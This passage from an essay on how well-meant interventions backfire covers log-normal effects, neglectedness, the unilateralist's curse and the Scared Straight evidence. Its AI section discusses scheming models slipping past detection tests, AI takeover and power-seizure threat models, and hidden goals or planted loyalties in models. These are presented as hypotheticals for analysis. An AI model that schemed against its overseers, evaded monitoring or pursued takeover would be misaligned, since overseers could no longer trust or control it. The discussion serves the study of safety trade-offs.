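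Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that estimating what even a simple programme achieves, such as handing out mosquito nets, means multiplying many independent quantities. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which most results are modest and a few are huge.

Suppose an intervention's effect is the product of six independent factors, each equally likely to be 3 or ⅓. The typical result is about 1. One intervention in 64 gets a 3 for every factor and scores 729, which is more than half of the total for all 64. The product of positive numbers is always positive, so the multiplication explains why effects vary so much in size but not why some are harmful. Whether an intervention does good or harm must depend on something else, such as whether new homes relieve crowding or attract more people than they house. If one intervention in ten does harm, regardless of the size of its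 effect, harms will be a ninth as common as benefits and just as unevenly distributed. If interventions with large effects do harm more often than those with small effects, extreme harms will be more common than that.

The argument from crowding out does determine how large the harm is. Someone who takes on a goal so valuable that reaching it would be an extreme success may deter a more capable person who would otherwise have noticed the need. Suppose success would save 100,000 lives, the first person has a 20 percent chance of achieving it, and the person they deterred would have had a 50 percent chance. The expected loss is then 30,000 lives, even if the project itself hurts nobody. Kokotajlo and Oprea stress that when a project backfires in this way, the failure is as large as the success would have been.

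Their final argument is from ignorance. Before anyone has studied an intervention, its effect could plausibly be positive or negative, and its size could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. A donor should be this uncertain, but that doesn't mean the actual effects vary as widely. Research might show that nearly all of the uncertain interventions do very little.

If both tails are heavy, a donor cannot judge a whole class of interventions by its best member, a shortcut William MacAskill once recommended. Suppose 99 projects in a class save 10 lives each and the hundredth causes 2,000 deaths. Almost every project succeeds, but the class as a whole causes a net loss of 1,010 lives. Kokotajlo and Oprea also conclude that stopping someone else's disastrous project may be among the best opportunities, since preventing an enormous harm is an enormous benefit.

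Some people reject the starting hypothesis. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether some worthwhile actions do hundreds of times as much good as others, because any outcome depends on a great many people. Its author later softened this view. If this is right, the best actions do less good and the worst do less harm than the hypothesis implies, since disasters also have many contributors. The essay still accepts that helpful and harmful actions differ massively, and that it is really important to find out which are which.

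### Is harm as likely as benefit?

There are good reasons to think the two tails are not equally heavy, and nothing above shows that they are. The most obvious reason is that people try to do good. Few charities set out to hurt anyone, and a person who aims at an outcome is usually more likely to achieve it than its opposite.

Good aims help only if people can predict what their actions will do, or can see the results and adjust. For centuries, doctors bled their patients to help them. Some patients recovered, and nobody could see what would have happened without the treatment. Large, new and complicated projects have the same difficulty. Even where good aims make harm rare, the average effect is negative if the typical harm is large enough.

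Another reply is that most failed projects do nothing, like a leaflet that nobody reads. The figures that Côté and Steuwer cite for social programmes support this. But a donor can learn little from those projects about the ones that have an effect. The reply also fails for actions that are bound to have large effects, such as passing a national law, and for projects that achieve nothing themselves and take money or attention that a better project needed.

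Feedback is a stronger reason to expect less harm than good. People stop when they notice damage, but they copy and expand what works, so harms stay small and benefits grow. If a village clinic makes its patients ill, people will soon stop going to it. Where this happens, feedback does limit how bad the worst outcomes can be.

Correcting a harmful action requires the damage to show up before it is too late to stop. Meadows describes an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so the water swung between scalding and freezing as she adjusted it. Power stations take several years to build and then last about thirty, which is why electricity companies keep building too many or too few. If damage to a system becomes permanent beyond some threshold, slow feedback can allow people to overshoot it and cause a collapse.

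Feedback can also encourage harm when the early results are good. In Forrester's model, all the failed programmes bring some improvement before conditions get worse, so a mayor who watched the first few years would want to expand them. Complaints also will not stop a harmful project if the people it hurts live elsewhere, have no vote or have not been born yet.

### Measured harm

The best-documented case of a well-meant programme that did harm is "Scared Straight", a type of crime prevention. Organisers take teenagers who have committed offences, or who seem likely to, into a prison, where inmates describe life inside, often very aggressively. The organisers hope the shock will put the teenagers off crime. *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine American trials from 1967 to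 1992, with nearly 1,000 young people. It was written for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. In each trial, researchers assigned teenagers to visit a prison or not, at random or by a method close to it, and compared the two groups.

The reviewers could combine reoffending figures from seven of the trials. Across these trials, the visits raised the odds of offending by a factor of about 1.7. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one. The combined result is hard to attribute to chance, although the trials were small and old. The programme was cheap, easy to run and aimed at young people whose lives could still change for better or worse. Visits continued for decades after the first trials, and in 2011 an American television channel began a series about them. The organisers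 saw frightened teenagers promise to reform, but could not see how the same teenagers would have behaved without the visit.

Finding out how common harm is requires counting the negative results across many programmes, because one bad programme can't show it. Some of those results will be negative by luck. If a programme has a small real benefit of 0.05 on some scale, and trial results typically miss the truth by 0.1 (their standard error), about 31 percent of trials will report a negative effect although the programme helps. Counting only statistically significant results removes most of these misleading results, but by the usual standard, a programme with no effect will still look significantly harmful in about 1 trial in 40.

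*Remittances and Economic Growth* (Cazachevici, Havranek and Horvath, 2020) collects 538 estimates from 95 articles of how remittances, the money that migrants send home, affect economic growth in the countries that receive them. About 40 percent of the estimates are positive and significant, 20 percent are negative and significant, and the rest show no significant effect. If remittances had no effect anywhere, chance alone should produce about 13 significantly negative estimates, but the collection contains more than 100.

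Chance cannot explain so many estimates of harm, but real harm is only one of the other explanations. Remittances are private transfers, not randomly assigned to countries. A weak economy drives people abroad, and they send money home, so slow growth may cause remittances and make them look harmful. Many of the estimates also come from the same articles and probably rely on overlapping data, so they amount to far fewer than 538 independent tests.

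An average can also hide harm to particular groups. Kono and Montinola (2009), in *Does Foreign Aid Support Autocrats, Democrats, or Both?*, found that aid helps both autocrats and democrats stay in power. Autocrats can save up a steady flow of aid and spend it in a crisis, while a single payment does more for democrats, who have fewer other resources to fall back on. Average survival alone would not show that the same kind of grant had strengthened a dictator in one country and an elected government in another.

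Small trials can miss real harm, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not show that a programme is harmless. Researchers may be slow to publish embarrassing results, and the organisations most willing to be evaluated may run the most careful programmes.

Trials are also practical only for certain kinds of action. They suit programmes with a comparison group and an outcome that appears within a few years, such as prison visits or training courses, but they can't test revolutions, because nobody can randomly assign countries to have one. The harms in Kokotajlo and Oprea's left tail are rare as well as large, so a sample of ordinary programmes may easily contain none. If each new project of some kind had a 3 percent chance of disaster, a researcher who examined 100 of them would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no disasters.

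## What it means that others have left a problem alone

Someone planning a new kind of project has no trials of it to consult, but can look at what others have done about the problem. If they have done nothing, there are three broad possible explanations: nobody noticed the opportunity or had an incentive to take it, people looked and found nothing useful to do, or they looked and decided that acting would do harm.

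80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* advises newcomers who spot a neglected approach in a delicate field to find out why more experienced people haven't taken it. The newcomers may have found a real gap, but others may have tried the approach and failed, or may be avoiding it because of a flaw that a newcomer can't see. The problem is equally neglected in all three cases, and the argument from diminishing returns applies to each, but the project's chance of doing good differs greatly between them.

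### Why nobody is acting

Some problems that seem neglected are not. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *Broad market efficiency* (2013), a blog post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In 2012 GiveWell became interested in meta-research, which studies how to make research more reliable, and could not find any major foundation working on it. When its staff looked more closely, they found several, along with other funders who paid for meta-research as part of their support for a particular science. People had also told GiveWell that far-fetched disasters were bound to be neglected, but tens of millions of dollars were already going to asteroid detection. Karnofsky concluded that there is no easy way to tell which areas lack money.

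He compares charity with a financial market, where traders quickly take any obvious chance of profit. People get recognition and satisfaction from doing good, and many deliberately look for what others have missed, so the easiest opportunities tend to go first. He thinks this process is far from complete. *How efficient is the charitable market* objects to effective altruists who cite his post as proof that charity is an efficient market. His own rule is to be suspicious of projects that look too good to be true.

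Good opportunities can remain open when people avoid them for reasons unrelated to their merits. *Market efficiency of philanthropy* suggests that donors may give too little to prevent global catastrophes because of scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a million victims than about a thousand. It also cites Paul Christiano's argument that philanthropists neglect work that won't reliably look like a good idea in retrospect. A grant with a 1 in 20 chance of preventing a disaster will usually achieve nothing, and even if it succeeds, nobody sees the disaster it prevented.

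Other people may also leave a problem alone because they don't care about it. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Brian Tomasik gave the example of insect suffering, which very few people care about nearly as much as the suffering of large animals. Karnofsky replied that if an opportunity looks wonderful only because one's values differ extremely from everyone else's, that is a reason to doubt those values, though not an overwhelming one. Tomasik answered that the strength of this reason depends on how much other people are trying to answer the same moral question. Most people have probably never considered whether insects suffer, so their inaction is weak evidence that insects don't matter.

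### How the explanation changes the odds

Suppose a donor has an idea that nobody has tried. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that others haven't noticed it or have no incentive to act. The table gives her estimate of the idea's prospects under each explanation.

| Why nobody has acted | Probability at first | Chance the idea helps | Chance it harms | Probability after asking around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
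| No notice or no incentive | 80% | 60% | 20% | 28.6% |
| Looked and found nothing useful | 10% | 5% | 5% | 35.7% |
| Looked and judged it harmful | 10% | 10% | 70% | 35.7% |

Weighting the prospects by the first column of probabilities gives the idea a 49.5 percent chance of helping and a 23.5 percent chance of doing harm. If the harm would be about as large as the benefit, she should go ahead.

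Then she asks around and learns that several experienced people have known about the idea for years. They would certainly know about it if they had looked into it, but she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that they would know about it if the explanation is a lack of notice or incentive. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of this discovery if that explanation is true, which gives 8, 10 and 10, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The idea now has a 22.5 percent chance of helping and a 32.5 percent chance of doing harm. It is as neglected as before, but she should no longer go ahead without learning more.

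So it matters who was in a position to look for a solution. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that a crowded problem may still have a neglected solution. But many people in a crowded field could have found that solution and rejected it, whereas in an empty field there may have been nobody looking.

Ten people's inaction is also weaker evidence if they all got their opinion from the same source. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 percent of people take their view of a topic from one guru. Their agreement is little better evidence than the guru's opinion alone, and much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their view independently.

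People who decide that an idea is dangerous often keep quiet about it, so an outsider may not be able to tell their caution from ignorance. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell no one. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have kept silent for similar reasons. Anyone who knew only that nobody was discussing such a bomb could have thought they were the first to think of it.

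### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) tell Rotblat's story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which is about situations where any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, confided in colleagues and so started Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge that decision, but they give a clearer example. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

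The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for someone to take a harmful action when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. In the paper's model, an action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* actors makes an independent estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and proceeds if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the probability of an error below *x*, then

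chance that at least one actor proceeds = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor proceeds only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time, and correctly holds back the other 84 percent. With five actors, all of them hold back 42 percent of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one proceeds 58 percent of the time. With ten actors, at least one proceeds 82 percent of the time.

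Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average of the estimates becomes more accurate, but the most optimistic estimate tends to get further above the truth, and the most optimistic person decides what happens. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

This bears on neglect because anyone about to do what others have declined to do may be the most optimistic person in the group. Suppose the true values of possible actions are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor whose estimate is +1 should then expect a true value of only +0.5, since high estimates are partly luck. If she learns that four equally well-informed people each estimated a value below zero, she should lower her expectation to about −0.5.

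She can draw this conclusion only if the others acted on their own estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* examines what happens if they don't. Fifteen researchers each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each researcher's impression is right 75 percent of the time. If they all follow their impressions and the paper is harmful, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one of them will publish it.

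A more careful researcher who favours publication notices that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. She infers that they all think the paper is harmful, so she stays silent too. But if the others reason the same way, they would stay silent whatever they thought, so she can learn nothing from their silence. The stable solution is for each researcher who favours publication to publish with a probability of about 15 percent. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then gets published 43 percent of the time, and a beneficial one stays unpublished 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

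### Sharing, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people in these situations to become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. There are several ways to follow it. With five actors and the same errors as before, the results are:

| How five actors decide | Chance of taking an action worth −1 | Chance of taking an action worth +1 |
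|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They share estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

Sharing estimates gives the best results in the table, but it can be difficult in practice. The actors may not know who the others are, or may still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish.

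People who cannot communicate can require a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. With four actors, the higher threshold lowers the chance that someone takes the action worth −1 from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. But each actor must know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be to set the threshold.

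Voting needs less information, but somebody has to choose the voters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among everyone able to take the action may leave out people who once considered it, judged it harmful and never acquired the means to do it. A vote among biologists who can build a dangerous virus would exclude those who chose other careers because they thought nobody should build one. A newcomer to a neglected field faces the same problem if they consult only the people still working in it.

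People can also defer to a group norm while still disagreeing with it. The norm can be arbitrary, such as letting the tallest person decide, but people are more likely to accept existing laws and customs. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. If there is no institution to defer to, each person can imagine a vote and act only if they think a majority would approve.

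80,000 Hours turns this into simpler advice. It suggests discussing a project with informed people in the field and dropping it if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm. It doesn't count people who only think the project won't achieve much, since every new project has doubters of that kind. The same distinction applies to people who have left a problem alone. If they thought work on it was a waste of time and were wrong, a newcomer could do a lot of good, or a lot of damage if the work is in fact harmful.

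### Whether conformity prevents too much good

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

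*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others to the list, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure not to act. They are loyal to friends, fear punishment, and may lose funding or promotion if they dissent. A principle of conformity would add to these pressures in every field. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they need to in order to avoid the curse. If so, a deliberate rule to conform would make them too cautious.

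The model can represent this objection. Suppose social pressure leads each of five people to underestimate the value of any unconventional action by 1. An action worth +1 then looks neutral on average, and a majority vote approves it only half the time. If each person is free to act alone, someone takes it 97 percent of the time. An action worth −1 looks worth −2 on average, so someone takes it only 11 percent of the time even without a vote. In this group, a rule of conformity would prevent far more good than harm.

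Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have been useful where people were too deferential for other reasons, as scholars often were before the Enlightenment. They doubt this is still true of science, where people win prizes for originality. They also suspect that the historical examples are misleading, because people remember the rebels who were right. The examples also don't all fit the model, which assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Another commenter on the essay argues that many of Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the Pentagon Papers revealed. If so, their silence was poor evidence that leaking would do harm.

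A more practical approach is to ask what would happen after a mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a scientist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on for testing, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such problems. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs fail, but the losses are limited and a few of the ideas turn out to be valuable.

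Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for very rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has no such protection. When engineers added lead to petrol in the 1920s, no government could detect and control the pollution. Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories. This limit on the principle is sensible, but neglected problems are often new or badly regulated, so many of them still call for caution.

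### When one person can block an action

The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. The most pessimistic person then decides, so good actions are taken too rarely. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and some vetoes may reflect an honest but mistaken view of what would help. *The unilateralist's curse an explanation* describes a fund that pays for a project only if all its managers approve. If a project is worth +1 and ten managers make the same kind of errors as before, at least one will object 82 percent of the time.

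What inaction tells us about an action depends on how many people it takes to act. Suppose ten people have independently considered an action that appears to be worth +1, and nobody has taken it. If any of them could have acted alone, it is very unlikely that all ten would have passed up an action that good, so it is probably worth less than it appears. If all ten had to agree, inaction is the normal result, because a single refusal is enough to block even a good action. A newcomer who finds that a good-looking reform has never passed should check whether many people rejected it or only one did.

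A veto can also stop people from developing ideas. Hirsch and Shotts (2023) model people competing to develop better policy proposals, which a veto player can reject. If the veto player is moderate, both political sides compete. If the veto player is more extreme, one side gives up, and at the furthest extreme nobody develops proposals and gridlock follows. Several good ideas could remain undeveloped, even though an outsider might conclude from the lack of proposals that there were none. But someone who wrote another proposal would probably achieve nothing unless they could also persuade the veto player or change the rules.

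### Directions that nobody is contesting

In *Policy Tug-O-War*, the economist Robin Hanson argues for working on policy questions that other people aren't fighting over. He imagines all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, such as the overall tax rate or the amount of regulation. Most political debate concerns only a few of them. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson compares the contested dimensions to ropes in a tug of war and recommends pulling them sideways. For example, a reformer could keep the overall tax rate the same and ask whether this year's taxes should depend on last year's income.

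Part of the argument concerns leverage. If a hundred people pull each end of a rope, one more person hardly moves it, and the other side may recruit someone in response. McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, models politics as a tug of war and finds that opposing efforts cancel out. A reformer whom nobody opposes avoids this waste. Hanson admits that unopposed proposals have more trouble attracting support and attention, but if the reformer only needs to convince one committee, a modest effort could change a law.

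Hanson also argues that sideways proposals are more likely to be improvements. Both sides have examined the main disputes for years, so a newcomer has little reason to think they know better. Few people have considered the other dimensions, so someone who studies one carefully might discover something others have missed. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify skipping the research and taking the lack of opposition as a sign that the proposal is sound.

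Hanson's argument also depends on why few people discuss the question. If people have overlooked it, there may be easy improvements. But Armstrong points out that institutions adapt to keep past problems from happening again. A tax rule that nobody discusses may have settled an old dispute, and a reformer who changed it could bring the dispute back.

People usually resist a proposal only if they notice it and expect to lose by it. In McMurray's model, political competition wastes effort but also weeds out inefficient policies, and a proposal with no opponents doesn't go through that test. A badly designed version of Hanson's tax idea could send large bills to people who had just lost their jobs. Few would have campaigned against it the year before, because they didn't know they would lose their jobs.

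## How efforts to make AI safer can do harm

People who work on AI safety try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including an AI takeover. Many effective altruists believe that extra work does more good there than almost anywhere else. Holden Karnofsky, who devised the three-factor framework and now works at the AI company Anthropic, more or less agrees. In 80,000 Hours' October 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects that excited him and said AI was probably the most important thing to work on. He also said it was a terrible cause for anyone who wants to feel sure of doing no harm. He doesn't think AI safety work beats other causes by many orders of magnitude, because it is so uncertain whether the work does good or harm.

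### How a good project goes wrong

Karnofsky's main example is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Suppose researchers invent a way to detect whether an AI system is scheming against its users. Other researchers might get excited about this method and drop a different approach that would have worked where this one fails. Or people might believe the problem is closer to solved than it is and work on other things. Karnofsky thinks the harm could be tremendous in either case.

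A partly successful safety method can raise the risk if people relax too much. Suppose 10 of every 100 models that a company trains are schemers. The company trusts none of its models and restricts them all, so each schemer has only a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the expected number of disasters per 100 models is 1. Then a new test catches eight of the ten schemers. The company lifts its restrictions, and each of the two remaining schemers now has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, which raises the expected number of disasters to 1.2. Because the test removes four fifths of the schemers, it does harm only if lifting the restrictions makes each remaining one more than five times as dangerous.

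Something similar may happen with ordinary safety equipment. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people are comfortable with a certain level of risk and take less care when a device protects them. It also cites a study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. But a rougher player in a helmet may still be safer than a gentler one without, so such findings make false reassurance plausible but don't show that its harm outweighs the protection.

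Safety workers can also turn people against their cause. Karnofsky has heard many stories of someone who did great safety work but badly annoyed one important person. He thinks this is a bigger danger in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, whatever someone is trying to achieve, some coalition wants the opposite.

A policy can backfire even if nobody opposes it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no rules. Suitable standards for both groups make it safer and better, because each group can count on the other to do its part. The model is a simplified game, but its result gives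 campaigners a reason to question whether a weak law is a harmless first step.

Even research that succeeds completely might do harm. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, pointed out that a group of people could use well-aligned AI to seize power. Karnofsky added that human control might not be the better outcome, since AI systems could have better values than the people controlling them. He said anyone who felt confident about such questions was mistaken.

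### Better than a coin toss?

Wiblin thought safety work had reasonable odds of doing good over the next 20 to 50 years. He expected most of it to make no difference in the end, but if an alignment or security project did have an effect, he put the chance that it would help at about 60 percent. Karnofsky accepted such odds for people with modest aims. But most people enter the field to improve the whole future of humanity, and he put their odds between even and 51 to 49. He would say much the same of mosquito nets judged by their effects on all future generations, so part of his pessimism is about the very long term and has little to do with AI.

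Wiblin then asked what would happen if every kind of safety work doubled in size. A 51 percent chance of helping seemed too pessimistic to him. Karnofsky agreed, because individual mistakes partly cancel out in a larger sample. If each project independently has a 51 percent chance of doing good and otherwise does an equal amount of harm, a group of 101 projects has about a 58 percent chance of doing good overall, and a group of 10,001 has about a 98 percent chance.

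So a donor could be confident in the field and still have almost no idea whether a particular project will help. That confidence depends on the projects being independent. If all 10,001 rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI will develop, they may all do harm, and the field is then hardly more likely to help than any one of its projects.

### Takeover by AI or seizure by people

Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In November 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that efforts to prevent an AI takeover can conflict with efforts to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. People who fear a takeover often want only a few organisations to build the most advanced systems, because two developers can agree to slow down more easily than ten and are easier for a government to supervise.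 Toner sees the logic, but says that if the plan works, a handful of people will control an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that small groups with that much power have usually treated everyone else badly.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which a few oligarchs could take power without a coup. The oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone believes, and people go along with the new order because they are getting rich.

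Suppose a government considers licensing only two companies to develop advanced AI. The policy would remove one fifth of the risk of an AI takeover, but it would add 1 percentage point to the risk that a few people seize power. If the two disasters are equally bad and do not overlap, the effect depends on how large the takeover risk was to begin with:

| Takeover risk before the policy | Takeover risk removed | Seizure risk added | Change in total risk |
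|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 1 point | down 9 points |
| 5% | 1 point | 1 point | none |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 1 point | up 0.98 points |

Wiblin told Toner that equally well-informed people put the chance of takeover anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent, and that discussion has not led them to agree. People at both ends could agree that licensing is a powerful intervention point and that few others are working on it. Even if they also agreed on everything the policy would do, one would be right to support it and the other to oppose it, given what each believes about takeover.

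Someone who can't tell which estimate is right could average them. If she gives the 50 percent figure a one in ten chance of being correct and the 0.1 percent figure a nine in ten chance, her own estimate is about 5.1 percent, and the policy just passes. High estimates raise an average a lot, so a fairly small chance that the pessimists are right can justify the policy.

But she should be equally careful about the other risk. If licensing adds 3 points of seizure risk instead of 1, takeover risk has to exceed 15 percent before the policy helps. The break-even point also rises if a seizure of power would be worse than a takeover. Karnofsky suggests it could be worse because human rulers may be more likely than AIs to inflict suffering deliberately. If a seizure is twice as bad and licensing adds 1 point of seizure risk, takeover risk has to exceed 10 percent.

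Toner thinks both risks may be high, so neither concentrating AI nor spreading it as widely as possible is likely to be the answer. She would like companies to disclose more, governments to hire more technical experts, and researchers to find out why AI systems behave as they do. Wiblin added research into finding hidden goals inside a model, since the same methods could reveal both goals the model picked up by accident and secret loyalties that someone planted in it. Such work looks better than licensing because it may reduce both risks. It could still backfire, because a would-be dictator could use the same tools to make sure an AI army was loyal only to him.

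Toner sees the same conflict in efforts to stop criminals from using AI to make biological weapons. The computing power needed to reproduce any given capability falls quickly after the first company achieves it. To keep that capability away from everyone else, governments would have to restrict and monitor computer chips ever more intrusively, and she expects determined criminals would get it anyway. She would rather use the years before it spreads to strengthen society's defences. Wiblin replied that good defences against engineered pandemics may be too hard to build, in which case restriction might be the only option left, despite its drawbacks.

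### Problems that leaders can see

In the cases so far, safety work does harm by changing what people believe or who holds power. It might also lead companies to release dangerous systems sooner. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not release an AI system, or allow its release, until it is solved. A problem is "illegible" if it is so obscure or easy to overlook that they would go ahead regardless. A chatbot that helps terrorists build weapons is a legible problem. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, discussed a much less obvious problem with Forethought, which is that AI systems' wisdom may lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, maths and science.

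Suppose the leaders of an AI project plan to release their system once problem A is solved, which will take six years. They have never noticed problem B, which will take eight, so B will still need two more years of work at release. If new researchers join the work on A and it is finished in four years, the system is released then, with B still four years from a solution. The researchers have done excellent work on a real danger but made the overall situation worse. They could instead have worked on B and solved it in six years, in time for the release, or persuaded the leaders that B mattered, which would have delayed the release until year eight.

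Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Work on a problem can also go from helpful to harmful once leaders take the problem seriously, because solving it may then hasten a release while other problems remain unsolved.

This argument gives a reason to favour neglected problems besides diminishing returns. Researchers and funders are likely to overlook the same problems that leaders overlook, so neglected problems are less likely to be the ones holding up a release. But a commenter on Dai's essay suspected that many entries on a list of neglected alignment problems would be neglected for good reason. Researchers who followed Dai's advice might leave urgent work for unproductive questions.

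The argument assumes that leaders will wait until someone solves the problems they can see, and several commenters doubted that they would. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. This is weak evidence about what leaders would do if a problem threatened their own lives. If leaders would release a system anyway, solving its visible problems makes it safer without speeding up its release. Dai answered that his argument then applies to whichever problems would delay a release. This keeps the argument valid but makes it much narrower, and it would apply to nothing if no safety problem could delay a release.

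A commenter also objected that a problem may be obvious to safety researchers but obscure to the executives who decide on a release. Much ordinary safety research would then count as work on illegible problems. Since legibility comes in degrees, solving part of a half-understood problem may also be a good way to get people to understand the rest.

Another reply draws on Paul Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models to give answers people prefer. As Dai summarises that defence, researchers may need to align today's models before they can learn how to align far more capable ones. Solving the visible problem would then be a step towards solving the obscure one, and would save time on both. Dai responds by looking for problems that are even more obscure. Another commenter thought this training method had made the hidden problems worse, in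 which case the work does harm even if it never leads to a model being released sooner.

### Risk that developers will accept

Safety research could also do harm even if developers understood the risks perfectly. A developer would receive much of the profit from an advanced AI system but bear only a tiny part of the harm from human extinction, so it might accept too much risk. Safety research could then lower the danger enough for the developer to release the system, but not enough for the release to be good for the world.

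Suppose a developer will release any system with less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the benefits to the world would justify a risk of only 1 percent. Its latest system has a 15 percent chance, so the developer doesn't release it. Safety researchers then cut the risk to 8 percent, and the developer releases the system. The researchers have nearly halved the risk of using the system, but the risk it poses to the world has risen from zero to 8 percent.

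The result depends on what would have happened without the research. If there was a 70 percent chance that the developer or a rival with the same technology would have released the system anyway, the risk was already 10.5 percent (70 percent of 15), and the research lowered it. In this example, the research helps overall if that chance was above about 53 percent. The example also assumes that an unreleased system never does harm. In practice, someone will probably release another one later, so holding back helps only if people use the time well.

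The kind of failure matters too. A cleaning robot that occasionally injures babies won't sell. If more research makes every kind of accident rarer, including the worst, then each improvement makes the world somewhat safer once robots are in use. But a company might cure the small accidents and leave a flaw that shows itself only in a much more powerful machine. The small accidents would have kept the product off the market and warned everyone that something was wrong. Without them, the company sells its robots, builds a better version and has no reason to expect trouble. (Many safety techniques also make products more useful, which adds to the temptation to release them.)

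The threshold argument is strongest if the problem is very hard, developers don't realise how hard it is, and the dangerous flaw stays hidden until late. In that case, a little research does almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe but a lot to encourage a release. If the problem is nearly solved, the same amount of research could prevent a catastrophe.

Neglectedness can increase the harm that safety work does. Companies have commercial reasons to fix the faults that embarrass them today, so an outsider who helps with those faults probably changes little. Companies have less reason to pay for abstract theory that any competitor could use, so an outsider who supplies it changes more. That larger effect is harmful if the theory turns out to be the last thing a company needed before releasing a system that still isn't safe.

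*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why safety research isn't enough on its own, even if some people are right that the trouble lies in developers' willingness to take risks and that research is needed to show them when to stop. Much of the research measures how dangerous systems are, and a measurement showing that developers should stop is useful only if someone is able to stop. If competition doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have only half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before more capable ones replace it. This supports combining safety research with work on ways to slow AI development, since a good enough way to enforce a stricter limit would prevent the release at 8 percent.

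### Whether safety only postpones failure

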